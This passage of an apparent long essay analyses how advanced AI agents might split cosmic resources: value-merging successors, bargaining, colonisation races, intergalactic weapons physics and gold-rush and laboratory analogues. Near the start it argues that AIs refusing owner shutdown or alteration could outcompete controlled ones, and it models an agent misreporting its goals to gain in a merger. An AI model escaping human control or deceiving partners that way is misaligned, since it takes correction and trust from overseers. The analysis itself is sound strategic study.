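Two AIs could merge without a formula for their values. They could find the parts of their networks that judge outcomes and train a successor on an average of the two judgements. They could also negotiate the successor's values in general terms, as people do when they write a constitution. But the less precisely an agent can describe its own goals, the harder it is to tell whether the successor has kept them. AIs with simple goals would therefore have an advantage. An AI that only wants to make paperclips could check this much more easily than one that cares about the many aspects of human welfare.

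Human control is another obstacle. *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* points out that an AI whose owners can shut it down or alter it seemingly could not merge with one that accepts no such control. Their successor could not both obey the owners and be free of their control. If merging brings large savings, AIs whose developers insist on control may fall behind.

### Checking the successor and setting the weights

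Dai's claim that one check is enough depends on how good the check is. The two AIs could build the successor in a place they both monitor and transfer their resources in stages. This would guard against a sudden theft, but not against a hidden flaw that has no effect until the transfer is complete. Gatlen's argument implies that a weaker AI could easily miss such a flaw. Neither original agent would exist after the merger to notice the mistake, whereas an inspector who misses one treaty violation can catch the next.

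Harsanyi's theorem does not determine what the weights should be. They depend on the units of measurement, because if B's utilities were doubled, its weight would have to be halved to leave the successor's choices unchanged. Stuart Armstrong's *Gains from trade* describes a project at the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre in Oxford, that looked for a single way to resolve negotiations or merge moral theories. Adding weighted utilities seemed right to the researchers, but every method of choosing the weights had problems.

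Agents that merge must bargain over the terms, just as agents that divide a stock do, and they can use the same rules, such as Nash's. But a merger gives them more to lie about. In the example with the shared product, suppose A claims to value it at 0.65 per unit instead of 0.8. Under Nash's rule, the agents then put only about 82 units into it and the rest into A's own product. A really gets about 84 instead of 80, and B gets 66. The lie would fail if B could read A's goals directly, so agents with readable goals would find it easier both to bargain and to check the result.

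### Many agents and long distances

With three or more agents, some can merge against the others. In the model of Acemoglu and his colleagues, agents with 3 and 4 units of power could together eliminate an agent with 5, and only their distrust of each other stops them. If those two merged, that distrust would be gone.

The agent with 5 units would anticipate this and could offer one of the others a better weight. The bidding could go on for a long time, but the first completed merger would end it, because its members could no longer accept other offers as separate agents. Each agent therefore has a reason to merge quickly, perhaps before it has checked its partner properly. All three could avoid this by merging at once, but they would need some way to stop two of them from merging first.

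A merged agent that spreads across space may not stay merged. Tomasik suggests that all parties could agree on one compromise design and send it out on every probe. No party could then cheat by settling more than its share, because every colony would serve everyone. But he doubts that minds which keep learning for billions of years can reliably preserve their goals. He also expects galaxies that are out of contact to diverge in their beliefs and values, which could eventually lead to conflict.

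Storing many copies of the original goals and correcting errors would help limit drift if the goals were separate from the rest of the mind. Even then, colonies could disagree about how to pursue them. A forum question, *Do agents with (mutually known) identical utility functions but irreconcilable knowledge sometimes fight?*, considers a community that has merged its goals and split into specialists. Each group may come to know things that the others can't assess, and may be tempted to impose its own approach on the others where their fields overlap. But drift is not a reason to prefer division, because if A and B each took half the galaxies, A's own colonies could drift apart in the same way.

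### A merger or a shared arbiter

A and B could instead remain separate and build an arbiter to enforce a division, like the treaty version of Consensus-1. A badly flawed arbiter could be as dangerous as a badly flawed successor, but its task is simpler because it has to measure who holds what without needing to know why anyone wants paperclips. A and B also survive to notice its mistakes and propose changes.

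Suppose an arbiter uses 4 of the 100 units, leaving 57.6 for A and 38.4 for B. A merger with fixed shares uses none and gives them 60 and 40, but it carries an extra risk that a hidden flaw leaves both with nothing. The merger is better only if this extra risk is below 4 per cent.

If merging also lets A and B make the product that both value at 0.8, each gets 80 when the merger works. A would then accept an extra risk of up to 28 per cent and B up to 52 per cent. But if the arbiter could enforce a contract to make it, each would get 0.8 × 96 = 76.8 without merging, and the limit would go back to 4 per cent.

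Merger is therefore most attractive when the agents would gain a lot from a joint project that an arbiter could not easily supervise. An arbiter could supervise a project to make staples with paperclips inside them by counting the staples. But to supervise the building of a society that both agents would admire, it would have to understand both agents' goals almost as well as a merged successor would, and the arbiter would be nearly as hard to check as the successor.

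## Who could reach distant resources first, and who could keep them

An agent that turns down both a treaty and a merger still gets whatever it can reach and hold on its own, which is its disagreement point. The expansion of the universe limits how far its probes can ever travel, and the energy needed for high speed limits how soon they arrive. How much the agent can keep then depends on whether later arrivals can drive out the first.

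### How much lies within reach

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, worked out what it would take to send a probe to every galaxy that a civilisation like ours could still reach. Their plan begins by taking Mercury apart to build a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors around the Sun. Early collectors power the mining of material for later ones, so the work speeds up and takes about 31 years. Fixed launchers, such as magnetic guns, then throw the probes out of the solar system, so the probes need fuel only to slow down when they arrive. Each probe carries a 30-gram machine that can build copies of itself from an asteroid.

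Sending two probes to each of 762 million galaxies at 80 per cent of the speed of light would use about six hours of the Sun's output if each probe carried a self-copying machine of about 30 grams. Nobody knows how to build one that light. With 500-tonne machines, the launches would use all the Sun's output for about 11,400 years, which is still short compared with a voyage of billions of years.

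Distance limits a probe's reach more strictly than energy does. The space between distant galaxies expands at an accelerating rate, so even a probe that coasts forever can reach only galaxies that are within a certain distance of us today. *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (Olson, 2017) puts that limit at about 16.7 billion light years for light. The table gives Armstrong and Sandberg's figures for slower craft. Its last column shows the launch mass of a probe that carries the 30-gram machine and brakes with a fusion rocket.

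| Launch speed (share of light speed) | Furthest reach (billion light years) | Bright galaxies within reach | Launch mass with fusion brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.0 | 116 million | 20 kg |
| 80% | 7.6 | 762 million | 13.6 tonnes |
| 99% | 13.3 | 4.13 billion | 1.28 billion tonnes |

A probe travelling at 99 per cent of light speed can reach about 36 times as many galaxies as one travelling at 50 per cent, because the number within reach grows with the cube of the distance. Fusion rockets are impractical for stopping the faster probe, but an antimatter rocket could do it with a launch mass of 3.2 kilograms. Slower probes can make up some of the difference by stopping on the way. According to Sandberg's later *Space races*, settlers who travel at half the speed of light and stop every billion years to regain speed get 86 per cent further than they would with a single launch, which gives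 them more than six times the volume.

Most reachable resources are far away, since about half the volume of any sphere lies in the outer fifth of its radius. An agent that values resources linearly should therefore care mostly about very distant targets.

### The richer group can win everywhere

If one solar system has enough energy to reach all of this, several agents inside it could each try. *Space races* models two groups that start from the same place at the same time. Suppose a group owns a mass M, turns a fraction f of it into probes and converts the rest into energy with no losses. The energy available is (1 − f)Mc², where c is the speed of light. Probes moving at speed v have a combined kinetic energy of (γ − 1)fMc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²). The factor γ is 1 at rest and grows without limit as v approaches c. Setting the two energies equal gives γ = 1/f, and therefore

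v = c√(1 − f²).

A group that turns half its mass into probes can launch them at 0.87c by converting the other half entirely into energy. If it turns only a tenth into probes and converts the rest, they travel at 0.995c. No known engine converts ordinary matter to energy this completely, so real probes of the same mass would be slower.

Suppose A owns 2 units of mass and B owns 1, and each sends identical probes, totaling 0.5 units per owner, to the same stars. B has to turn half its mass into probes, so they travel at 0.87c. A needs only a quarter of its mass for probes, so it can launch them at 0.97c. At a star 1,000 light years away, A's probe arrives after 1,033 years and B's after 1,155. A's probes reach every other star first too, so B gets nothing, even though it started with a third of the resources.

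B could send a fifth as many probes, using a tenth of its mass to make them. At 0.995c, they would reach B's chosen stars before A's probes. But if A can see the plan, it can copy it, and matching every launch would take exactly as much mass as B owns. A can therefore send slightly faster probes to those stars and still have almost 1 unit left, enough to send the rest of its probes at about 0.92c.

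The result changes if B picks its stars at random and hides the choice. A can then be sure of winning only by sending all its probes faster than 0.995c. That would take more than 5 units of mass, and A has 2. If A keeps to its original plan, B gets its fifth of the stars.

When rivals start far apart, each is closer to some galaxies than the other is. Olson assumes that whoever reaches a galaxy first owns all of it. Suppose a young civilisation sees another one begin to spread 3 billion light years away and launches its own probes at once. Its rival has kept expanding while that light was travelling. Beyond a certain point, faster travel for both helps whichever started first. If both can travel at up to 0.75c, Olson's formula gives the latecomer about 16 per cent of the volume it could have had alone. If both can travel at 0.99c, it gets less than 1 per cent, and that volume is less than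 a tenth of what it would get at 0.75c.

### Speed limits and secret launches

Gas and dust limit how close a probe can get to the speed of light. At 0.87c, the thin gas between the stars would hit the front of a probe with 46 kilowatts per square metre, about 34 times the strength of sunlight at Earth. Sandberg calculates that a one-metre cube would reach the melting point of iron at about 0.997c, although a long, thin probe could go faster. A large enough grain of dust would destroy a small probe. Armstrong and Sandberg would therefore send 40 probes to each galaxy at 0.99c, compared with two at 0.8c.

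A speed limit helps the poorer group, B. Once both groups' probes travel as fast as probes can, A's extra mass lets A send more probes but not faster ones. If A sends two probes to a star for every one of B's, and luck decides which arrives first, B wins about a third of the time. The richer group may therefore get everything when probes travel below the speed limit, but only a share proportional to its resources when they travel at the limit. Sandberg adds that A could use its spare resources to settle safe targets and leave the risky ones to B.

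At the limit, an earlier launch also matters more. But leaving early can be a mistake while engines are still improving, because a faster craft launched later may overtake. Over a distance L, waiting d years to travel at v₂ instead of v₁ leads to an earlier arrival if L/v₁ − L/v₂ is more than d. If a group can launch at 0.90c now or at 0.95c later, the later craft will reach a star 1,000 light years away first as long as the wait is no more than 58 years. For a star 4 light years away, the wait would have to be less than three months. Over a billion light years, a gain of one billionth of the speed of light justifies a year's delay.

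Groups that want distant galaxies should therefore wait until their technology stops improving. If they then race openly, the richer group wins, so the poorer group does better to leave early and in secret. Suppose the poorer group launches probes at 0.95c, and the richer group notices 20 years later and sends its own at 0.96c. The faster probes take the lead only after about 1,800 light years, so the poorer group reaches any closer star first.

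A poorer group can also arrive first by settling nearby stars before it launches for a distant target. In one of Sandberg's examples, the first group has 80 per cent of a solar system's resources and sends probes straight to a target 200 light years away, where they arrive after 240 years. The second group's probes would take 361 years if sent directly. If the group first settles nearby stars and pools their resources for a faster launch, it can arrive after 214 years.

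This works only if the first group leaves the nearby stars alone, which Sandberg calls a major strategic mistake. The example also leaves out the time needed to turn a new star system into a launch site. Sandberg cites an earlier estimate of about 40 years, which would erase the second group's lead here. The delay matters much less over longer distances. The stars nearest the Sun are therefore worth more to the racers than their mass alone suggests, so two agents may fight over them even if both mainly want distant galaxies.

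### How much of the prize the race would burn

Hanson expects this kind of competition to use up much of what the racers want. In *The Great Filter*, he suggests that colonists may launch ever faster and riskier probes on ever longer journeys for a chance to be first. In an exchange with Wei Dai, he added that a wave of colonists might already have passed through our part of space without staying long.

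The blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2012) poses the problem as a contest between two neighbouring civilisations. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. If the Locusts have a large advantage, they either take nearly everything or force the Eudaimonians to burn most of what they win to keep up.

Sandberg gives several reasons to expect less waste. One is that selection would have few generations in which to favour the fastest colonists. Hanson's colonists make many short hops, with many generations along the way, but in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, probes go straight to distant galaxies and can reach every star in two or three stages.

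Speed limits also make it pointless to burn more than a certain amount of material. The radius from which a group must gather material grows only with the cube root of γ − 1. Even if probes could reach a γ of 100 million, the group would have to harvest a region only 464 times as wide as for a γ of 2. Sandberg points out that a single solar system can supply the launches at a γ of 2. So even at the higher speed, the group would burn a tiny volume compared with what it could reach.

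Waste is also limited because the racers can burn only what they own until their first probes arrive. Two agents that burned the whole solar system in a race for the reachable universe, which Sandberg estimates has about 10²² stars, would waste a negligible share of the available resources. Losses would be large only if the race restarted at each stop, with every colony using up its star to launch the next wave. That could happen if two rivals kept reaching the same galaxies within a few years of each other.

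Sandberg still sees risks in settlement. Groups already at the speed limit might send huge numbers of extra probes hoping for a lucky win, as in the contest model, where rivals use up much of the prize competing for it. He also warns that bad ground rules would be very hard to correct once colonies were too far apart to coordinate. He cites an argument that matter and energy could be up to 10³⁰ times more valuable if agents saved them for the distant future, so even a dispute that only made agents hurry could lose a great deal of value.

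### Beams between galaxies

These models assume that the first to arrive keeps what it finds. In a 2025 essay, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that this is roughly true of whole galaxies because war between them is defence-dominant, meaning that an attacker needs more resources to take territory than a defender needs to hold it. Rob Wiblin makes the case for this in a talk for 80,000 Hours. He imagines two equally advanced civilisations 2.5 million light years apart, each using the energy of a whole galaxy. Each can attack with lasers, very fast projectiles or invasion fleets.

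Lasers give no warning, since nothing travels faster than light. Wiblin describes Dyson swarms throughout one galaxy firing at a single planet in another, with a combined power of 10³⁵ watts. If all of that hit Earth, it would deliver enough energy in about two milliseconds to blow the planet apart.

The beam would need a much wider aperture than the thousands of kilometres Millidge thought sufficient. A beam spreads as it travels, and its spot is about 1.22λL/D wide, where λ is the wavelength, L is the distance and D is the width of the sending aperture. At a wavelength of one micron, a spot 400 kilometres wide at 2.5 million light years needs an aperture about 72 million kilometres wide, roughly half the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

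Critics of intergalactic beams have made mistakes in the other direction. The anonymous review *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?* says the aperture must be 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ metres wide, over a thousand times the width its own formula gives. *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* (2026) concludes that beams work between stars but not between galaxies, partly because it calculates that a one-kilometre aperture would make a spot 3 light years wide. The correct width is about 190 times the Earth-Sun distance, so the beam would be about a million times as intense as the article states.

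An aperture of 72 million kilometres would fit inside the Dyson swarm that Armstrong and Sandberg describe, which is about 116 million kilometres across. The aperture's parts would have to stay aligned to a fraction of a micron, even though light takes four minutes to cross it. That would be extraordinarily difficult, but it would not violate any known law of physics.

The attacker may not need such a narrow beam. An aperture of 5,000 kilometres would make a spot about 5.8 million kilometres wide, several times the width of the Sun. If the swarms aimed 10³⁵ watts at that spot, the small fraction that hit the Earth would still carry enough energy to blow the planet apart in about eight minutes. Separate beams could overlap without the galaxy-wide synchronisation that the anonymous review calls impossible. Millidge's error therefore does not refute his claim that lasers could destroy fixed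 targets.

The attacker's main problem is aiming, because it sees its target as it was 2.5 million years ago and its beam needs another 2.5 million years to get there. Stars and planets move predictably enough to hit after such a delay, but a habitat with an engine can change course. If we ignore gravity, changing its velocity by 1 metre per second during those 5 million years could put the habitat up to about 1,000 times the Earth-Sun distance from its expected position.

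A habitat that changes its velocity only slightly is still not safe. Suppose the attacker wants to deliver 10¹⁰ joules to each square metre, enough to vaporise about a tonne of rock. A beam of 10³⁵ watts could cover the whole disc where the habitat might be in about two hours. If the habitat instead changed its velocity by 1 kilometre per second, covering the disc would take about 250 years, and the habitat is only one of many. Sweeping the entire face of a galaxy like ours with the same energy per square metre would take this beam more than 2 billion years. Changing velocity by 1 kilometre per second takes half a million joules for each kilogram of the habitat, less than the energy needed to boil away a litre of water.

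The defence is therefore to pull hydrogen out of stars and spread it among billions of habitats that keep changing course. Wiblin accepts that this is somewhat less efficient than building around stars, and defenders would bear that loss even if nobody attacked. Dispersal would not hide them, because they would still give off the same waste heat, as the anonymous review notes. The review also rejects Millidge's idea of sheltering behind a black hole, because the black hole's gravity would focus light onto the region behind it.

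### Projectiles and invaders

At 0.9c, each kilogram of a projectile carries as much kinetic energy as about 28 megatons of TNT, so the projectile needs no warhead. Its sensors can search for targets during the last part of the flight, and small thrusters are enough to correct its aim if a habitat tries to dodge.

However, a projectile is slower than the light that reveals it. If the defender sees the launch, it has about 280,000 years to prepare for a projectile that travels at 0.9c. If it first sees the projectile 1,000 light years away, it has 111 years, and at one light hour it has less than seven minutes, because the projectile has covered most of the distance by the time the light arrives. The defence therefore depends on sensors placed far outside the settled region. Attackers could shorten the warning by keeping their projectiles cold and dark, or by launching them faster. At 0.99c,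 a sighting at 1,000 light years gives only ten years' warning.

A defender that has seen a projectile only has to push it off course. Wiblin suggests using lasers to blind its sensors, melt its surface and nudge it into empty space. The anonymous review objects that a nudge would not be enough. It assumes that making a million-tonne projectile miss a target 100 kilometres wide means changing its sideways speed by 25 metres per second, and estimates that this would take about 10²⁰ joules.

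That figure looks too high, since the pressure of the laser light alone could deflect the projectile with about a fifth as much energy. But even 10²⁰ joules is less than a millionth of the energy the attacker used to launch it. The objection shows that deflection is harder, but the defender still has the advantage. A more serious danger is that the attacker sends so many projectiles and decoys at once that the lasers cannot deal with them all in time.

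Invasion fleets would also have to slow down. Wiblin expects this to take thousands of years, during which their bright exhaust would point at the defenders and make a surprise attack difficult. The anonymous review points out that a magnetic sail could brake against thin gas without fuel, though it too would give off radiation. The invaders would then have to fight a civilisation with all its industry around it, while their own supplies were millions of light years away.

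A single small probe would be much harder to spot than a fleet. If one of Armstrong and Sandberg's 15-tonne probes spread its braking over a thousand years, it would release only about 30 gigawatts on average, the output of 30 large power stations. If it landed unnoticed, it could copy itself and attack from inside, where the delays are much shorter. A defender would have to watch for unexplained industry throughout its galaxy for as long as it had an enemy.

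Millidge's conclusion seems likely to hold for two equal and well-prepared galaxies. The anonymous review agrees, though it rejects several of his steps and objects that assuming equal sides largely guarantees the result. An attacker with a thousand galaxies could probably overwhelm a defender with one. Whether it would gain by doing so depends on how many resources the attack would use up, which nobody has calculated in any detail. Wiblin argues that even an agent that wants only paperclips would make more of them by staying at home. If galaxies are as defensible as Millidge thinks, an agent would have to risk far more than one star system to win a galaxy, which eases the worry that Fearon's model raised about space.

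### Where attack could still win

Arriving first gives much weaker ownership of nearby stars than of distant ones, because defences take time to build. A probe that has just landed has only the sensors and lasers it brought, so a rival that arrives soon afterwards would face it on nearly equal terms. In the race between A and B, A's lead grows by about 0.12 years for every light year travelled, reaching six months at the nearest star and 122 years at a distance of 1,000 light years. If A needs 31 years to build a Dyson swarm, B's probes would arrive before it was finished at any star closer than about 250 light years.

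An established owner can also be easy to attack, because its most productive structures may be unable to dodge. Examples include a Dyson swarm and a large computer whose parts must stay close together to exchange signals quickly. An agent that values fast thinking might keep such structures and accept the risk. The Earth is especially vulnerable because its orbit is predictable and almost everything people value is on it.

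Some weapons might make dispersal useless. Physicists do not know whether empty space is in its lowest energy state. If it is not, and an agent could trigger a collapse to a lower one, the change would spread at close to the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. Setting off supernovae would do less damage but could still ruin large regions. An agent that wants resources would gain nothing by using such a weapon, but it might gain by threatening to. Millidge's case also assumes known physics. Faster-than-light travel would remove the delays the defence depends on. Hacking might too, since an attacker that could take over the defender's machines with a message would not need a fleet.

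Conditions are very different inside one solar system, where the agents would start. Centauri Dreams' *Beamed Propulsion and Planetary Security* (2024) describes Hibberd's calculation of how far from Earth large laser arrays would have to be to avoid endangering it. The largest array it mentions is 1,000 kilometres wide and would propel a 10-ton spacecraft to the stars. By the same formula as before, such an array could in principle focus its beam to a spot less than 20 centimetres wide at the distance of the Sun. The beam would take about eight minutes to arrive instead of 2.5 million years, so dodging it would be much harder. Agents could even take energy from each other without firing, because collectors close to the Sun shade those further out.

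This does not prove that attack would win at short range, since defenders there would also see more and react faster. Townsend (2020) argues in *Strategic Choice and the Orbital Security Dilemma* that states are wrong to think attack has the advantage in the space around Earth. In Townsend's view, this belief feeds a security dilemma, in which each state's efforts to protect itself make the others feel less safe, and leads states to rule out ways of reassuring each other that might have worked. AI agents with better models of combat might avoid this mistake, but they would have no experience of war in space to learn from.

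### Burning what an invader wants

An owner that cannot stop an invasion could still make it worthless. Sandberg assumes that nobody can take resources that someone else has claimed, partly because an owner able to turn matter into energy could use a scorched-earth tactic, dissipating its stars rather than surrendering them. The invader would then have used its own resources on the invasion without gaining the stars.

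Suppose B holds stars worth 100 units, and A would certainly capture them if it invaded but would use up 5 units doing so. If B can destroy 96 units before it loses control, A captures only 4 and has a net loss of 1, so it does better not to invade. If B's defences forced A to use up 30 units, B would need to be able to destroy only a little over 70. A modest defence and the ability to destroy some of the stars can therefore deter an invader together when neither would be enough alone. The ability to destroy resources also helps to protect a division against coalitions, because a division is more stable when seizing the stock would destroy more of it.

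The threat is more believable than many others. If B is about to lose everything and cares only about its own resources, it loses nothing by carrying out the threat. But A could offer B 10 units to hand over the rest undamaged. B would then prefer surrender to destruction, and A would gain 85 units. To deter A, B has to commit in advance to refusing such offers, for example by building a system that destroys the stars automatically when it detects an invasion. A false alarm would then destroy the stars needlessly, and a surprise attack on the system could disarm B before it had time to respond.

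As Sandberg notes, this kind of deterrence works only if the invader wants the resources. An agent that wanted to stop B from making something would welcome B burning its own stars. B might also prefer to give up its stars intact if people or other minds it cared about lived around them, and a rival that knew this would not believe the threat.

### What each agent could expect without a deal

Before any probes leave, the disagreement point depends on how the race would go. Take agents A and B again, with two thirds and one third of the solar system, and call everything within reach 100 units. In an open race below the speed limit, A gets about 100 units and B gets nothing. If both can reach the limit and their luck is independent from star to star, A gets about 67 and B about 33. Secret launches would give B between 0 and 33, or even more if A noticed them late. Even with their resources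 and goals unchanged, the two agents could expect very different results depending on dust, engine design and how well they can watch each other.

A peaceful race would also use up very little compared with the resources at stake. Agents that value resources linearly would then gain little from a deal over a race, and A may see no reason to offer B more than B could win by racing. If B values each additional unit of resources less than the last, it would give up a lot for a guaranteed share, but that willingness weakens its bargaining position.

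B's strongest bargaining tool may be the threat of war inside the solar system. If it had a 30 per cent chance of winning such a war and would lose little by fighting, it could demand about 30 units even if it were certain to lose the race. But this chance disappears once A's probes are out of reach. Before then, B is in the position of Powell's declining side, which attacks because no later promise can make up for what it is about to lose. The danger of war may therefore be greatest just before the first launches, when the agents are close together and nearly all the resources they will ever own are still unclaimed.

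After settlement, an agent can expect to keep roughly what it holds. If A has 60 units of resources and B has 40, and conquering B's share would use up more than 40 of A's units, then neither can get much from the other by threatening to invade. Wiblin concludes that a relatively brief land grab, lasting perhaps a few million years, could determine how the universe is divided for the rest of its history. Trade could still improve on that division where the owners want different things.

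The same security would protect an agent that broke its word. If A promised B a thousand galaxies in return for a peaceful launch and later refused to hand them over, B could not take them by force, and policing the promise across millions of light years would be very difficult. B should therefore insist on getting its share at the start, by launching its own probes at the same time as A, toward galaxies that A is not targeting.

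## How people and animals divide resources without an enforcer

The California gold rush is a well-known test of the models of arming and possession, because thousands of armed strangers arrived on land rich in gold when no law settled who could dig where.

### A gold field without law

Umbeck (1977), in *The California Gold Rush*, asked whether people in that position would agree on rights or resort to violence. James Marshall found gold on 24 January 1848, nine days before a peace treaty made California American. On 12 February the military governor, Colonel Mason, abolished the Mexican rules for acquiring mineral rights without replacing them. Congress passed no mining law for California until 1866, so the miners were trespassing on federal land until then. Mason had too few soldiers to remove them. His force shrank from about 1,059 men in April 1847 to about 660 in 1848, partly because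 soldiers earning $7 a month deserted for the mines.

Umbeck found no agreement from 1848 that gave a miner his own piece of ground. Instead, small groups shared a cradle, a rocking box that washed gold out of dirt, and split what it caught. The finder kept any nugget over half an ounce. Umbeck thinks this exception saved the partners the trouble of watching each other, since a man could easily pocket a nugget. Fine gold was harder to steal because it collected in the cradle, which they emptied together. Up to 10,000 people mined that year, nearly all with guns, yet Mason reported very little crime. Miners kept finding new deposits, and moving on was easier than fighting for someone else's spot.

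Gold-bearing ground in California became scarce in 1849, when nearly 40,000 people arrived by ship alone. The miners in each district met and allowed each man a claim of 10, 30 or 100 feet square, depending on the district. He had to mark it and keep working it, and in return the others would help him drive off intruders. At Jackass Gulch, a miner lost his claim if he had enough water to work it but stayed away for five days without a good excuse.

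Umbeck collected nearly 200 of these agreements, and majority votes had decided the terms of every one. He points out that if miners are about equally skilled with guns, the majority would also win a fight. A vote among such men therefore shows which side would win without anyone having to fight, and the losers have little reason to reject the result because they are still outnumbered. On one crowded river bar, men without claims far outnumbered those who had them. They voted to cut every claim to 40 feet and let miners choose claims in order of arrival, and the holders had to accept it.

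In Cole and Ostrom's *Property in Land and Other Resources* (2012), the historian Andrea McDowell describes a stronger claim that Umbeck made later. He argued that a miner could spend his time digging or fighting for more ground, and would stop fighting once the extra ground was worth less than the lost digging. In his account, the miners wrote the claim sizes that such fighting would have produced into their codes, without actually fighting. McDowell objects that lost hours of digging don't measure what a miner risks in a gunfight. She also reports other scholars' objections that Americans hardly ever fought each other over claims, and that the miners said their rules gave everyone an equal chance.

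The lack of fighting is weak evidence against Umbeck's argument, since parties who can predict the result of a fight don't need to have one. But the codes cannot show whether force or fairness determined the size of the claims, because equally armed men could have settled on equal shares for either reason.

### How secure a claim was

A miner's right to his claim lasted only as long as he used it. In another chapter of Cole and Ostrom's book, Karen Clay and Gavin Wright examine 52 mining codes from 1850 to 1852. All of them set the size of a claim, 47 limited how many claims a man could hold, and 42 required him to work his claim. Miners most often got a claim by claim jumping, which meant taking over one that its holder seemed to have abandoned.

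*Order Without Law?* (Clay and Wright, 2004) argues that the mining codes gave as much attention to the rights of claim jumpers as to those of holders, which led to chronic insecurity and litigation. Clay and Wright attribute this balance to the race to find a few rich deposits. Most claims turned out to be poor, so a miner who defended his claim one week might be looking for somebody else's the next. Umbeck had thought the claims were secure, partly because miners spent large sums on ditches and sluices that would not pay off for months or years. Both accounts could be right, since a miner busy building a sluice was at less risk of losing his claim than one who had left it idle.

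Gold miners seem to have respected each other's claims mainly to avoid conflict. *Real Property, Spontaneous Order, and Norms in the Gold Mines* uses eyewitness accounts to test the economist Robert Sugden's idea that order can arise wherever following the rules helps people avoid damaging confrontations. The accounts indicate that miners reasonably expected a claim holder to defend his rights, and that the parties to a dispute accepted an arbitrator's decision. The miners' system resembles the possessor convention in the hawk-dove game, with an added rule about when possession ends.

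The system did not depend on American democracy. McDowell describes similar mining claims in recent gold rushes, including one in Brazil in the 1980s, among miners who knew nothing about California. She attributes the resemblance to the gold, which lay so near the surface that anyone with simple tools could dig it, and only armed guards around the clock could have kept others away. Rules of this kind might suit scattered asteroids, but they would not suit a single factory that makes advanced chips, because one owner could guard it.

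The written rules were also an imperfect guide to what miners did. *Mining Camp Democracy* (Limbaugh, 2022) cites a study of 25 camps which found that miners were more likely to follow the codes in small camps where people had similar backgrounds. In Limbaugh's own records from Montana and Idaho, much depended on the district recorder, who registered claims and knew where the best prospects were. At Bannack, Montana, the recorder entered 44 claims in the name of the governor's niece, all on the same veins where the governor held claims. AI agents that let one agent keep their records would face the same risk of favoritism.

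### Outside the agreement

Umbeck's account of peaceful agreement leaves out most of the people who already lived in California. The historian Benjamin Madley found that vigilantes, militiamen and soldiers killed between 9,492 and 16,094 California Indians from 1846 to 1873, and probably more. According to the USC Shoah Foundation's *Benjamin Madley presents on the genocide of California Indians*, massacres had begun in the central mines by 1849. Indians killed fewer than 1,500 non-Indians over the whole period.

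The difference in strength explains these killings better than a lack of government does, since the state raised money for the militias and Congress later paid many of the bills. Miners made agreements with people who could hurt them, but they took land from people who had little ability to fight back. Americans also used force to expel miners of other ethnic groups, and McDowell finds that modern gold rushes have little violence except between groups of different tribes or ethnicities. So even if powerful AI agents divided resources peacefully among themselves, that would not be evidence that they would leave anything to weaker parties.

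The newcomers were also violent toward one another. Roth calculates in *Homicide Rates in the American West* that an adult who lived in San Francisco from 1850 to 1865 had at least a 1 in 203 chance of being murdered. In eight other California counties the risk was at least 1 in 72. *The gold rush and afterwards* lists disputes over land and mining claims, along with duels and gambling, among the causes of San Francisco's killings. These figures cover whole counties, not just the camps, but they make it unwise to generalise from Mason's report, which dates from a summer when there was still plenty of gold for everyone.

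Clear ownership may matter more than who defends it. The American government assigned homesteads to settlers but left much of the enforcement to them. Edwards and Robinson (2019), in *You gotta fight for your right?*, found that additional homestead claims led to a negligible increase in homicides. By contrast, California's squatter wars of the 1850s and 1860s took place where land rights were extremely uncertain. Clay (2005), in *Anarchy, Property Rights, and Violence*, notes that the rivals there could have limited the damage with enforceable contracts but rarely did.

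### Theft in the laboratory

Experimenters can change the rules of a small economy and observe the result, which historians of the gold rush cannot do. In *Exchange, Theft, and the Social Formation of Property* (Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson, 2010), people could produce goods, trade them and take them from each other at no cost. Bart Wilson describes the set-up in *The Property Species*, an interview on the Free Thoughts podcast. Each player made red and blue items on a screen and earned money by moving them to a house. Players who specialised and traded could earn about three times as much. The instructions explained how to move items but never used words such as "steal".

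In an earlier version, players could only give items to other people. Once they could also take items, most sessions turned into chaos, with goods flying across the screen and players accusing each other in the chat. Wilson recalls that only one or two of a dozen sessions settled on rules about what belonged to whom. In the groups that succeeded, people organised themselves, understood what they could gain from trade, persuaded each other that everyone would benefit from ending theft, and then stopped stealing.

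The researchers also gave some groups ways to protect their goods, which on average made matters worse. Wilson says players who could shut out thieves tended to shut out everyone, which stopped trade as well as theft. Good defences could likewise keep AI agents safe but prevent the exchanges that would benefit them most.

Whether people take or share depends on the set-up. In *Experimental Tests of the Tolerated Theft and Risk-Reduction Theories of Resource Exchange* (Kaplan, Schniter and colleagues, 2018), players had plenty at different times and could resist a theft, though resisting left both sides worse off. Both conditions should favour cooperation, since a thief risked a loss and each player would soon need the other. Many players began by taking from others, but over time they shifted to giving when they had a surplus and receiving when they did not.

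A lack of enforced property can also have lasting effects. In *Historical Property Rights, Sociality, and the Emergence of Impersonal Exchange*, Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson gave groups different histories before letting them trade between three villages. Groups that had lived without enforced property found it harder to build the relationships that long-distance trade required.

### Force and side payments

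Other experiments test what happens when taking uses up resources. Hirshleifer's paradox of power predicts that a poorer rival will catch up, but only if force is not too decisive. Suppose A has 160 units of resources and B has 40, and each divides them between production and weapons. If m, which measures how decisive force is, equals 1, B puts everything into weapons and gets about 45 per cent of the output. If m is 4, B still puts everything into weapons, but A gets about 84 per cent of the output, more than the 80 per cent of resources it started with.

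In 1998 Yvonne Durham, Hirshleifer and Vernon Smith tested the model's main prediction about inequality with people who earned real money. As predicted, poorer players gained on richer ones when force was less decisive, and richer players pulled further ahead when it was highly decisive.

In 2013, Erik Kimbrough and Roman Sheremeta studied whether people would pay a rival to stay out of a costly contest. In the simplest contest over 100 units, each of two equal rivals expects a net gain of 25, so one could offer the other 26 to withdraw and keep the remaining 74. If the recipient could take the payment and fight anyway, theory predicts that nobody would offer anything and every pair would fight.

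Binding offers reduced conflict, but recipients rejected 30 per cent of them, even though the offers were more generous than the theory predicted. Offers that did not bind the recipient also helped, though less. Avoiding contests accounted for 87 per cent of the savings with binding offers but only 39 per cent with non-binding ones, where the rest came from players who still competed but spent less. Fearon's commitment problem did affect these players, but voluntary payments seem to have created enough goodwill to reduce it.

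### Why resident butterflies win

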